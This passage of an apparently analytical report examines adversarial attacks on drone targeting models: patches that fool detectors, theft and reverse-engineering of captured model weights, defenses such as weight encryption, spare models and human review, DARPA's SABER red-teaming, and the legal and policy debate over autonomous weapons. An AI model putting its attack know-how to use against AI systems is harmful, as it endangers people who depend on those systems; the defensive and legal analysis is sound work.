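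In the 5.6 seconds before the impact, the software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded the record of her past positions each time, so it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. It also assumed that anything labelled "other" was standing still. Zhang and colleagues recommend software that keeps a list of the objects around it and matches each new detection to that list, whatever the current label. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and US accident investigators reported that the updated version would have prevented the collision.

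The same report suggests shrinking or enlarging each frame and running a separate model at each scale. A computed patch works only over a limited range of sizes in the picture, so at least one model should detect the vehicle. If the models disagree, a person can check the image. This argument is untested, and a pattern covering a whole vehicle would probably work over a wider range of scales than RAND's patches did.

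Sensor fusion suits a surveillance network better than a small attack drone. RAND's scenario combined cameras, radar and intercepted signals from several platforms. A cheap drone may carry only one camera, and adding sensors or models increases its weight and uses battery power and some of the 33 milliseconds available for each frame.

### Locking up the weights

A developer can encrypt the model file, so that someone who copies the storage gets only scrambled data. But the onboard computer needs the key to run the model, and a drone built to work under jamming can't rely on fetching it from a server. The drone has to carry everything needed to decrypt its own model, so the strength of the defence depends on where the key is stored and how hard it is to reach.

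Protected processors are the usual answer. These are sealed-off parts of a chip that the rest of the device can't inspect. They are too small and slow to run a whole network, so designers leave most of the work to the ordinary graphics processor and disguise the weights it handles. *MirageNet* describes one such scheme, in which Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), of China's National University of Defense Technology, split each weight into parts:

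true weight = visible part + secret multiplier × shared part

Suppose the true weight is 7. The graphics processor stores 1 and 3, and the protected processor stores the multiplier 2. For an input of 10, the graphics processor returns 10 and 30, and the protected processor computes 10 + 2 × 30 = 70, which is 7 × 10. The true weight never appears outside the protected processor. The real scheme also adds false parts, shuffles their order and adds random noise to the inputs.

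Schemes that disguise only some of a network's weights run faster but have protected models poorly. One altered 0.002% of the weights. A trained network's weights form a smooth curve when sorted by size, but the altered ones show up as clumps, so an attacker can find them and retrain only those. Schemes that disguise every weight are generally much slower, which is a serious problem for a drone that has to process 30 frames a second.

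Zheng and colleagues assume that nobody can read the protected processor, but accept that an attacker can still train an imitation on the model's outputs. The first assumption is reasonable when the attacker is a customer with a phone, but less safe when it is a state laboratory that has recovered dozens of identical computers and is willing to destroy some of them. A US project aims to measure how exposed a system is to model theft before it is fielded. ExecutiveBiz's *CTC, West Point's RRC Partner on AI Security Assessment Tool* describes software that tries to steal models to find out which designs and safeguards resist theft best.

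Giving each drone a slightly different variant of the model limits what one capture reveals, but somewhat reduces accuracy. Using a separate encryption key for each drone would not solve the problem, because every drone would still hold the same model.

Loading the decryption key just before launch, into memory that is erased when power is lost, would help more. A wreck with a dead battery would then contain the encrypted model but no key. The drawbacks are that a brief power failure in flight leaves the drone without its model, and launch crews have to handle keys under fire.

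Erasing the model on capture has a similar trade-off. A trigger sensitive enough to fire after every crash may also fire during a hard manoeuvre. Erasure also needs power, which a crash may have cut. Suppose one drone in a hundred lands with its storage intact, and erasure works 99 times out of 100. Erasure then lowers the chance that the enemy gets at least one readable copy after 1,000 launches from almost 100% to about 10%, but after 10,000 launches the chance is 63%.

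### Spare models and the retraining race

If the weights will eventually leak, the owner can prepare by keeping spare models in reserve, a defence that Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested. The owner splits the training data, trains a separate model on each part, fields one, and replaces it with another once there is good reason to think the enemy has it.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small image classifier on all of their data, and it was right 18% of the time under attack by someone who knew nothing about it. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, scored only 10% to 12% under the same attack. The full model scored 8% when the attacker had its weights. Splitting the data therefore lowered accuracy under attack by 6 to 8 points while the model stayed secret, and raised it by only 2 to 4 points once the model was stolen. Zhang and colleagues think splitting makes sense only when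 theft is very likely or data is nearly unlimited. Theft may be that likely for drones that crash over enemy territory every day.

The alternative is to retrain quickly after each attack. The RAND team compares this to radio and radar in the Second World War, when each side repeatedly defeated the other's equipment and the advantage went to whichever side noticed and replaced a defeated system sooner. Retraining against a known pattern is easy, so an attack may work only until somebody discovers it.

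Discovery is the slow part, but the owner can speed it up by having people check a random sample of the scenes that the model reported as empty. If 2% of those scenes contain a hidden vehicle, checking 100 of them gives an 87% chance of finding at least one, but if only 0.2% do, the chance falls to 18%. A drone without a radio link sends back no scenes to check.

A miss alone also doesn't show why the model failed to detect a vehicle. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, written for the British foreign ministry, lists the difficulty of telling a malfunction from an attack among its main findings, and recommends recovery plans and fallback options. An army that treats every miss as an attack will waste effort on retraining, but if it always blames the weather, it may fail to counter effective enemy camouflage for months.

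### A person who confirms the target

People are hard to fool with computed patterns, so a human check is a strong defence in principle. In RAND's scenario, analysts review only the model's positive detections, so they catch false positives but not vehicles that the model missed.

How much human review helps depends on how well people do it. Suppose a careful reviewer checks the detector that flags 45 hostile and 47.5 harmless vehicles, rejecting 80% of the wrong flags and mistakenly rejecting 5% of the right ones. That leaves 43 right and 9.5 wrong, so 82% of the approved targets are hostile. A hurried reviewer who rejects only 20% of the wrong flags and none of the right ones leaves 45 right and 38 wrong. About 54% of the approved targets are then hostile, little better than the 49% without review.

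The time available for checking targets is shrinking. At African Lion, a US-led exercise in Morocco in 2026, Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) that a targeting decision had taken three minutes, when five years earlier it might have taken two or three hours. A person still approved the target, but the report doesn't record how much of the three minutes that person had, or how often people rejected what the software proposed. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

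People also stop checking systems that usually work. The Uber car had an operator on board to take over if the software failed, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone. It also criticised the company for doing too little about operators' growing complacency. A drone operator has more reason to pay attention than a test driver on a familiar loop, but an analyst who has approved 50 correct detections in a row is in much the same position. High confidence scores make the problem worse. The US Air Force model that was 25% accurate and 90% confident would have encouraged its reviewers to trust results that were mostly wrong.

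Jamming prevents a person from checking the target at the moment of attack, so someone must decide beforehand what a drone does when it loses contact. If it breaks off, a jammer can protect any target. If it continues towards a target that a person has already marked, the attack still follows a human decision, but nobody can cancel it when a civilian walks into view. If it picks its own target, no human checks that choice. Even when the link works, a video lag of two or three seconds means that a drone flying at 20 metres a second is 40 to 60 metres ahead of where the operator sees it.

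Human confirmation therefore works best where operators have time, a reliable link and a manageable number of detections, as in planned strikes on fixed sites. It is weakest in fast attacks near the front, where the pressure to automate is greatest.

### Testing the whole system

Most of these results come from laboratory tests of one defence at a time. DARPA's SABER programme is meant to test complete systems. According to the programme's official page, *SABER*, nobody has demonstrated attacks of this kind in operational settings, and the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". DARPA wants a standing red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years.

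In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, who manages DARPA's SABER programme, argues that research has concentrated too much on the model and too little on attacks through the sensors, data links and surroundings. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that tampering with the computer that runs the model counts as a valid attack.

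No results from the exercises appear to be public yet, because the contracts are recent. DARPA announced the programme in March 2025, but BAE Systems' contract dates from 1 February 2026, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). The software company Kitware (2026) announced its own two-year, $4 million contract, which includes field tests, in May 2026. Bastian described four months of planning, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, a similar stage with drones, and a final stage to write up the lessons. If this schedule began in February 2026, the drone exercises will start around March 2027.

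## What do the laws of war and military policy say about these failures?

No treaty deals specifically with adversarial patches or stolen weights. Most of the general rules that apply to them are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Türkiye never joined the Protocol, but its two central duties also bind them under customary law. An army must distinguish civilians from fighters and attack only fighters and military objects. It must also take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify a target and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

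These duties fall on the people who plan and order an attack. A mistake does not always breach them, because lawyers judge commanders by what they knew or should have found out at the time. A commander whose drone hits a bus because of an unknown weakness in its detector may have acted lawfully. If the enemy has recovered several intact drones of the same type, the commander should expect the enemy to be searching the model for weaknesses, and not knowing about them becomes a weaker excuse.

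When a drone picks its own target, people have to take most of the precautions before launch. Outlook India points out that the operator may not know which object the weapon will attack, or when. If the drone has no radio, its operators can choose only the area, the time and the list of targets, and they will not see any disguise the enemy adds after launch.

### Reviewing a weapon against attacks not yet invented

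Article 36 of the Protocol obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers generally read this as covering the weapon's normal, expected use. Enemy countermeasures are a normal part of war, so a review that tested a recognition model only on undisguised vehicles would be incomplete, although reviewers cannot test a pattern that nobody has computed yet.

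More testing does not solve this problem. If a weapon picks no wrong target in 300 trials on randomly chosen scenes, its error rate on such scenes is probably below 1%, but an opponent looks for the few scenes on which the model fails. Reviewers can insist on limits that still work when the model is wrong, such as a short flight time and use only in areas without civilians.

Davit Khachatryan, in an essay on military AI and the laws of war, calls for adversarial testing before fielding and for recurring legal reviews. The Protocol does not specify how often to repeat a review. New weights can change what a weapon attacks, which is a good reason to review every retrained model, but reviews delay replacements. Under the earlier rough estimate, in which an opponent needs 40 days to exploit each new model, a review that lengthened the replacement cycle from 60 to 70 days would raise the average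 success rate of the opponent's patterns from 53% to 59%.

The Pentagon is trying to shorten such delays for counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 that asks for legal reviews within ten days and bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Retraining may barely alter a model or may cause it to make different mistakes, so only tests can show whether new weights are a material change.

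A model becomes riskier to use if the enemy steals a copy, even though its weights stay the same. Article 36 applies to new weapons and methods, so the theft alone probably does not require a new review.

### Who answers for a strike that a disguise caused

Most of the law's duties fall on whoever carries out an "attack", which the Protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary. Launching a drone clearly fits this definition. Painting a pattern on a wall involves no violence, but the pattern may determine whom the drone kills.

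Jonathan Kwik's 2024 article *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* examines which side should bear the attacker's duties and proposes a model based on foreseeable harm. Kwik is a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague. In a shorter post for Articles of War, *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare*, he observes that many states have warned that military AI must withstand countermeasures, but few have explored how countermeasures interact with specific legal rules.

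If an army paints its tanks so that detectors miss them, an enemy drone may find no tank, fly on and hit a farm lorry. The army could hardly have foreseen that strike, so under a foreseeability test responsibility would probably stay with the drone's owner, who chose a weapon that keeps searching. If the army instead puts patterns on civilian buses so that enemy drones mistake them for troop carriers, the deaths are foreseeable and intended, and the army should bear the duties of an attacker.

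A decoy tank parked in a village street is a harder case. The army that put it there only wants the enemy to waste a drone, but it can foresee damage to nearby houses. The Protocol also requires defenders to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks, as far as feasible.

Under the Protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians. A drone's owner who learned that the enemy was marking buses would therefore have to change the model, restrict where the drones fly or stop using them in that area.

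Any such test requires evidence of why the drone struck. Khachatryan suggests recording in each system's logs who is responsible for what, so that investigators can trace a fault to its source. This could work for software on a server, but a drone that has no radio and explodes on impact may leave no log. An enemy can also remove the pattern it painted.

### Lawful ruse or forbidden treachery

The Protocol allows armies to deceive each other with ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. A computed pattern that hides a tank, or makes an isolated shed look like one, fits that list. A trick that sends an enemy drone into the enemy's own tanks probably does too.

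Treachery, which lawyers call perfidy, is narrower. It means killing, injuring or capturing someone by leading an adversary to believe that the law protects the attacker, with the intent to betray that belief. A soldier commits perfidy by raising a white flag and then shooting the troops who come to accept the surrender. Pretending to be a civilian can also count.

Computed patterns make the ban on perfidy harder to apply. A pattern on a tank might look like random splinters to people but lead a model to label the tank an ambulance. No person has been deceived, and a network has no trust to betray, so a literal reading might allow the trick. *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, a 2026 Articles of War piece by Kwik, Samuel White and Velenczei, rejects that reading. It argues that the ban exists to keep legal signals reliable, because those signals make restraint possible in war.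 Its test would be whether the signal led the person or machine receiving it to act as the duty to respect protection requires.

This is the better reading because the trick could endanger real ambulances. If tanks regularly passed as ambulances, the other side might remove the ambulance label from its model or stop sparing vehicles the model labels as ambulances.

In some cases, it would remain unclear whether using a pattern is perfidy. The Ukrainian company ZIR's model has a label for civilian cars. If a pattern makes such a model label a tank as a civilian car, and the weapon is set to spare civilian cars, the drone spares the tank because it appears to be civilian. If the pattern only lowers the tank's score below the threshold, the drone also flies past, but the tank has not appeared to be protected. The crew may not know which will happen, since a pattern designed to lower one score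 can raise another. Perfidy also requires that someone is killed, injured or captured through the deceit, so a crew that uses the pattern only to survive has probably not committed it.

Software could also cause a violation that no one intended. Suppose an army trains its drones to spare vehicles marked with a red cross, and the enemy runs a program that searches for any pattern that makes those drones turn away. The program could produce a red cross, which the Protocol forbids a tank to display. *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Kwik and Wiese, 2025) raises this kind of danger. Developers could reduce it by adding a penalty for protected emblems to the program's loss function, much as researchers already penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce.

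### Studying and reusing a captured model

The law on capturing a model is clearer. In the August 2026 essay for the Lieber Institute, White starts from the established rule that an army may take and use its enemy's military property. A state may dismantle a captured radar to learn how it works, so White sees little reason to bar it from extracting and reverse-engineering the model in a captured drone. Scholars disagree about whether "war booty" is still a separate legal doctrine, but White thinks they disagree only about the legal basis for capture.

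White cites Article 53 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, which allows an army to seize movable state property that can serve military operations. That article was written for occupied territory, so the right to keep a drone found on a battlefield rests more on customary law. Some models belong to companies rather than states. Article 53 also lets an occupier seize privately owned munitions, but requires it to return them and settle compensation when peace is made. Returning a model file would accomplish little if the army had already copied and retrained it.

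White concludes that the existing rules may be enough, but that lawyers need to understand capture differently, because it now transfers what a system has learned as well as the equipment.

The Protocol could still require a legal review before the captor uses the model. White asks whether a captured model that has been substantially retrained is a new weapon under Article 36, and notes that the original owner's review may offer little guidance. The law gives the army that lost the model no way to stop the captor from studying it, so any protection has to come from measures such as encryption and retraining.

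### The Pentagon's directive

US policy deals with enemy interference more directly than the treaties do. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Developers must include anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, and design AI components to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, officials must confirm before fielding that developers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

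The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. It lists spoofing, decoys and enemy infiltration of the supply chain as possible causes of failure, so it covers both evasion and poisoning. But it defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. If the model misses a disguised tank, the weapon has failed, but no unintended engagement has occurred.

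If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must stop or request input from an operator. This safeguard works poorly against adversarial examples because a fooled model can be wrong with high confidence, so the weapon may detect no reason to stop.

The directive also requires a new senior review if the expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different from those the earlier approval covered. The capture of a model could meet that condition even if its weights have not changed. However, the directive does not require an army to replace a captured model.

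Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this senior review. Some supervised defensive systems are also exempt, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need. A drone that locks on to a target chosen by its pilot would therefore not need the review, although a pattern might mislead its tracker. The rules on testing and tampering would still apply to it.

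In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use. The official also said that a human operator had always been in the loop under the directive. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it also covers autonomous weapons.

President Trump ordered changes in a memorandum signed on 5 June 2026. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. In early December, the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version.

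Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned the speed of the change in a letter to the Pentagon. He warned that a serious incident could cause the United States to lose access to foreign bases or airspace, which would give adversaries a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating hastily fielded systems. He also noted that the memorandum encourages the use of commercial and open-source AI, which an opponent can study too.

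### Geneva in 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of arms. On the night of 4 September 2026, the convention's group of government experts reached consensus on basic elements for defining these weapons and their use, according to Italy's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The elements are not a treaty, but a future treaty could build on them.

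The group defined the weapons by what they can do rather than by what their designers intended. According to the UN's automatic transcript, the chair explained that a weapon can fall within the definition if it chooses its own targets from a category, but is treated differently if people have already picked a particular formation. The Pentagon's directive makes the same distinction, so a drone told to attack any T-72 it finds counts as autonomous under both definitions.

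The text became weaker in the final days. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, citing The Washington Post, reports that US and Russian diplomats removed requirements that autonomous weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that a person check certain targets identified by AI before a strike. A reliability rule would have given reviewers a clear reason to reject a model that a printed pattern can easily mislead. The general duties of distinction and precaution still apply.

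Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not require states to share source code or training data. It also said that each state would conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations.

It is less clear how far the September elements cover tampering and capture. In the UN (2026) transcript of 3 September, the chair summarized only the main recent revisions and mentioned neither. Armenia regretted that the draft left out the transfer of such weapons and their possible diversion to others. The same group's non-binding guiding principles from 2019 do include physical security, protection against hacking and data spoofing, and the risk of terrorists acquiring the weapons among the things states should consider.

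The review conference ran from 16 November to the morning of 21 November, past its scheduled end on 20 November. Members agreed to a two-year process in which government experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

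The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. ICRC (2026) also recommends limiting the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would exclude civilian cars that soldiers are using, but it would not prevent a model from mislabelling a bus as a tank. Negotiators would also have to decide whether a model is "unpredictable" if it performs well in tests but fails against a pattern computed from a captured copy of the model.

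## Should lethal systems rely on learned models?

A weapon can use a learned model to follow a target that a person has picked or to pick the target itself, and the dispute is mostly about the second use. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, excludes lock-on guidance and planning software from its definition of them. Most of the evidence in favour of learned models, however, comes from weapons that only follow a target a person has picked.

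### When jamming cuts the link

Ukrainian developers automated the last part of a drone's flight because Russian jammers kept cutting pilots' connection to their drones. NORDA Dynamics had supplied more than 50,000 of its Underdog lock-on modules to frontline units by the end of 2025, according to The New York Times. Users report far more hits with this kind of guidance. CSIS reports that guided drones often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine, and that soldiers can learn to fly them in 30 minutes to a day.

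These benefits are large for an army with fewer soldiers than its enemy. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, wants robots to fight wherever possible and calls this "the way to save the lives of our soldiers" in Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones* (2026).

But a person picked the target in nearly all of those attacks. Whether a jammed drone has to pick its own target depends on how far the jammer reaches and how far away the pilot can lock on. Early Underdog modules could steer a drone for its last 400 metres, which had increased to 2,000 metres by summer 2025. If a jammer blocks the last 1,500 metres, the pilot can still choose the target and the newer module can steer the drone to it. If it blocks the last 5,000 metres, the pilot never sees a moving target up close, so only a drone that picks its own target can attack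 it. The pilot of a drone on a fibre-optic cable stays in control throughout because radio jamming doesn't affect the cable.

Jamming is therefore a good argument for letting a drone choose its own target mainly where the target moves, the jammer's range exceeds the drone's lock-on range, and a control cable is impractical. A longer lock-on range also increases the time a drone can fly with nobody able to call it off. At 20 metres a second, that time is 100 seconds for a drone that loses its link just after locking on from 2,000 metres.

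ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper aimed at the US Congress, treats lost communications as the strongest case for autonomy. ARI thinks a failure would also do the most damage in that situation, because nobody could recall the weapon. It concludes that the arguments for and against autonomy come from "the same set of facts".

### People pick wrong targets too

Defenders of learned models point out that the alternative is a tired, frightened or badly informed person. Former officials attribute the bombing of the school in Minab to human error, and Ukrainian soldiers sometimes destroy their own drones. Fedorov said as minister that computer vision finds hidden vehicles and soldiers that a person would struggle to spot (24 Kanal, April 2026). According to CSIS, such software also counters decoys that deceive the eye. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a US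 think tank, adds that people sometimes commit atrocities on purpose. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he expects autonomous systems that can do the task to outperform people under normal conditions but fail badly outside them.

The evidence on accuracy is less favourable. In the one side-by-side comparison, from 2024, human analysts were much more accurate than Maven, and a Ukrainian drone maker thinks automatic targeting misses most camouflaged targets on his front. These findings are compatible with Fedorov's, because software that examines every frame of a hundred video feeds will find some vehicles that analysts never looked at, even if it misjudges individual vehicles more often than they do.

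That is a reason to let a model suggest targets. To justify letting it choose them alone, advocates would have to show that it does better than a person using it. Scharre prefers combining the two wherever possible, because software is faster and more consistent, while people cope better with surprises.

The ICRC doubts the promise of precision altogether. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it writes of today's most technologically advanced wars that "we have not seen better outcomes for civilians". This is a fair warning about sales claims, but civilian outcomes across a whole war also depend on how many targets commanders choose to hit and how much harm they accept. Those outcomes are therefore weak evidence of whether a particular model identifies a tank better than a person does.

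### Are the attacks too hard, and the repairs quick enough?

Zhang and colleagues at RAND provide the best evidence that calculated attacks are impractical, since their patches stopped working above about 30 metres. Their field tests are a reason to worry less about printed patterns, at least small ones. But the tests don't show that models are hard to fool, because an opponent can fool them without any calculation, using nets, smoke or wrecked tanks.

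The claim that learned models are easier to correct than soldiers is stronger. Ukrainian developers train small models on small sets of pictures so that they can update them quickly. An army can send one corrected file to thousands of drones, but it has to teach every soldier separately.

Soldiers can adapt sooner than learned models to a trick that someone has noticed and can describe. If the enemy starts using wooden tanks with no tracks, an officer can describe them over the radio and the troops can act on it the same afternoon. Developers first have to collect pictures of the decoy, label them, and retrain and test the model. Once the model is updated, though, software spreads the lesson more evenly than people do. Retraining helps most with tricks that are hard to put into words, such as a slight change in how a vehicle looks from above.

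### An opponent who goes ahead anyway

US officials rely heavily on the argument that refusing to use learned models in lethal systems would give an enemy the advantage. In a targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the Pentagon wrote that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's current AI tools "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

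Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May that the directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries can do. His examples in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* are machines that hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and an interceptor in space that would have about 90 seconds to hit a hypersonic missile. Both are good cases for autonomy, but neither requires the machine to tell a troop carrier from a bus, so they are poor evidence about drones that hunt vehicles near villages.

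Fedorov calls autonomous weapons the new nuclear weapons and says they will protect the countries that own them. Večernji list's *Budućnost ratovanja* describes his plan for a thousand operators to control 100,000 or more drones at once, which is meant to be enough to stop any attack. Each operator would have at least 100 drones, and spending only five seconds on each would take more than eight minutes, so most of the drones would have to operate without a person's attention most of the time.

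The nuclear comparison also fails on security. Stealing a warhead's design doesn't let an enemy make the warhead miss, but an enemy who obtains the model a swarm carries can test disguises against it for months, and the swarm's owner might not find out until the day of the attack. ARI argues more generally that poisoned data, adversarial inputs and jamming can turn an army's dependence on autonomy into a weakness its enemy can target.

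The ICRC answers the arms-race argument with the precedent of 1995, when states banned lasers designed to blind people before armies had used them widely. The precedent is encouraging, but the two cases differ in important ways. A blinding laser is a distinct device with a narrow purpose, whereas a drone that locks on to a pilot's target and one that picks its own may differ only in their software, so inspectors would have more trouble detecting violations. Armies also want these drones more than they ever wanted blinding lasers.

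### The same weakness in every copy

Scharre warned in 2016 that autonomous weapons of one type could all fail at once, because whatever goes wrong in one can go wrong in the rest. His worst case was "mass fratricide", in which many weapons attack their own side.

If each of 100 drones has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target on a mission, and their errors are independent, an average of one drone per mission will do so. The chance that ten or more will is less than one in ten million. If all 100 drones instead share a weakness that makes them fail together on 1% of missions, the average is still one wrong attack per mission, but on one mission in a hundred all 100 attack the wrong target. The average error rate therefore doesn't show the risk of many drones failing at once.

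Other weapons can share faults too. An opponent who spoofs GPS, the satellite positioning system, can mislead every bomb that steers by it, and planners who work from the same outdated target list will repeat its errors. Armies can reduce the faults that drones share by loading different models on them, though this takes more work and sacrifices some accuracy.

An adversarial pattern looks unlikely to cause mass fratricide at present, since no published physical test has made even one friendly vehicle look hostile to a model. A good disguise is more likely to leave a whole fleet unable to find its targets, which could lose a battle even if no one is killed by mistake. Ordinary changes such as the first snow of winter can have the same effect, because they can reach every copy of the model at once.

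Lost weapons make this problem worse. The New York Times reports that by 2025 Russian specialists had written two technical reports on the American-backed Bumblebee drone, one of them after taking apart a damaged drone. They praised its chips and noted defects typical of a prototype. An enemy can learn something from any lost weapon, but a lost rifle doesn't make an army's other rifles less effective. CSIS reports that Ukraine's enemies can copy a drone's hardware within weeks and that encrypted software slows them down much more. Encryption, variety and frequent retraining would weaken both this objection and the one about shared failures, but wouldn't remove either.

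### Testing against someone who searches

An opponent looks for weaknesses in situations that testers did not think to try. Suppose a model has 50 weaknesses, and the owner's testers find and correct 45. An enemy with a copy captured before the corrections finds five of the original 50 at random. The chance that at least one of those five remains uncorrected is about 42%. An enemy with a copy of the corrected model would do better, because it would waste no effort on weaknesses already fixed.

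The owner's real odds may be better. Some weaknesses are much easier to find than others, and both sides would tend to find the easy ones. The owner also has the training images and can start searching before the weapon enters service. But retraining can create new weaknesses while it fixes old ones, and nobody can count how many a network has.

Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets if people are confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Tests on a fixed set of scenes cannot give that confidence, because an enemy can change the scene. ARI wants Congress to require a document listing each system's tests, training data and known failures before the Pentagon signs a contract. This would help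 buyers, but adversaries would have reason to steal the list of failures.

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called it "an unacceptably dangerous proposition" to let machine-learning algorithms control autonomous weapons. In Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), they described such software as writing itself. That description fits the few experimental drones that keep learning in flight better than it fits most drones, whose models have fixed weights after training. Models with fixed weights can still produce unexpected outputs. In its legal paper, the ICRC proposes prohibiting weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and it expects users to account for spoofing and adversarial attacks.

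Read strictly, a requirement that weapons be predictable might exclude every neural network, because nobody can predict which objects a detector will mislabel. A looser reading requires only that the weapon's effects be predictable. For example, a commander can predict that a drone confined to an empty stretch of sea will not hit a school.

### Objections to a model that nobody could fool

If a model could identify every object correctly, whatever paint or netting covered it, a stolen copy would be of little use to an enemy. There would still be several objections to using the model in a lethal system.

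The campaigner Anna Hehir argues in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026) that algorithms "perceive patterns, not context". The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands. To a sensor, this may look like a soldier about to shoulder a weapon. Better engineering could reduce such errors, since larger models take in far more of a scene than a drone's detector does. But attackers can fake any gesture that reliably makes drones turn away, and an army that loses soldiers to the trick may stop honouring the gesture.

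Whether a person is a lawful target can depend on facts that a picture doesn't show. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The civilian keeps legal protection from attack if the aim is to sell the weapons, but loses it for as long as the theft lasts if the aim is to help the enemy. Neither a learned model nor a drone pilot could tell which from the video. The pilot can ask someone, wait or follow the thief, though, and the law requires anyone in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian.

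*AI and Autonomy in War* (2018), from the US defence research organisation CNA, makes the general argument that such fears ignore the larger process around a weapon, in which people study intelligence and plan the attack. This is a good answer for a strike that staff prepare over several days, but a weak one for a drone without a radio that searches a city for fuel tanks.

Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, told the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026 that human judgement remains necessary for every attack even if a system could apply the law accurately, Elbalad News reported. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, told The New York Times that the capacity to select targets autonomously is "a moral line that should not be crossed".

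The answer depends largely on what counts as a human decision. The ICRC accepts that a person always decides to launch. A defender of autonomy can argue that a commander who sends drones into an area has judged the attack, just as one who orders an artillery barrage has. Critics reply that the artillery commander knows where and when the shells will land. That difference is real, but it shrinks as the drone's area and flight time shrink. The commander of a drone confined to one field for five minutes knows nearly as much as the artillery commander. Anyone who shares Asaro's view will still object, however tight the limits.

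In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president warned of a world where accountability is "increasingly elusive". In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, asks who would be responsible if a weapon attacked a civilian vehicle after adapting to battlefield data: the commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained the model or the authority that certified it.

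If investigators have a model's fixed weights and the recorded frame, they can run the frame again and reproduce the error, whereas a soldier's memory changes. Good records would therefore settle many disputes about what happened, provided that they survive the explosion. Even with a perfect model, they wouldn't settle who should be held responsible. If the model correctly labelled a lorry that was carrying farm workers, somebody would still have to explain why the lorry was a target.

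Hehir also raises two objections that grow stronger as models improve. First, the laws of war assess civilian harm one strike at a time, so an army could carry out 1,000 strikes in a day that each killed ten civilians, find each one lawful, and kill 10,000 people. Piloted weapons can do this too, but cheap, accurate automatic ones would make it easier. Second, a machine that can reliably tell one group of people from another would let a government or a terrorist hunt down members of a group. Engineering can't fix this, because the danger comes from the machine working as designed.

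### Objects but not people

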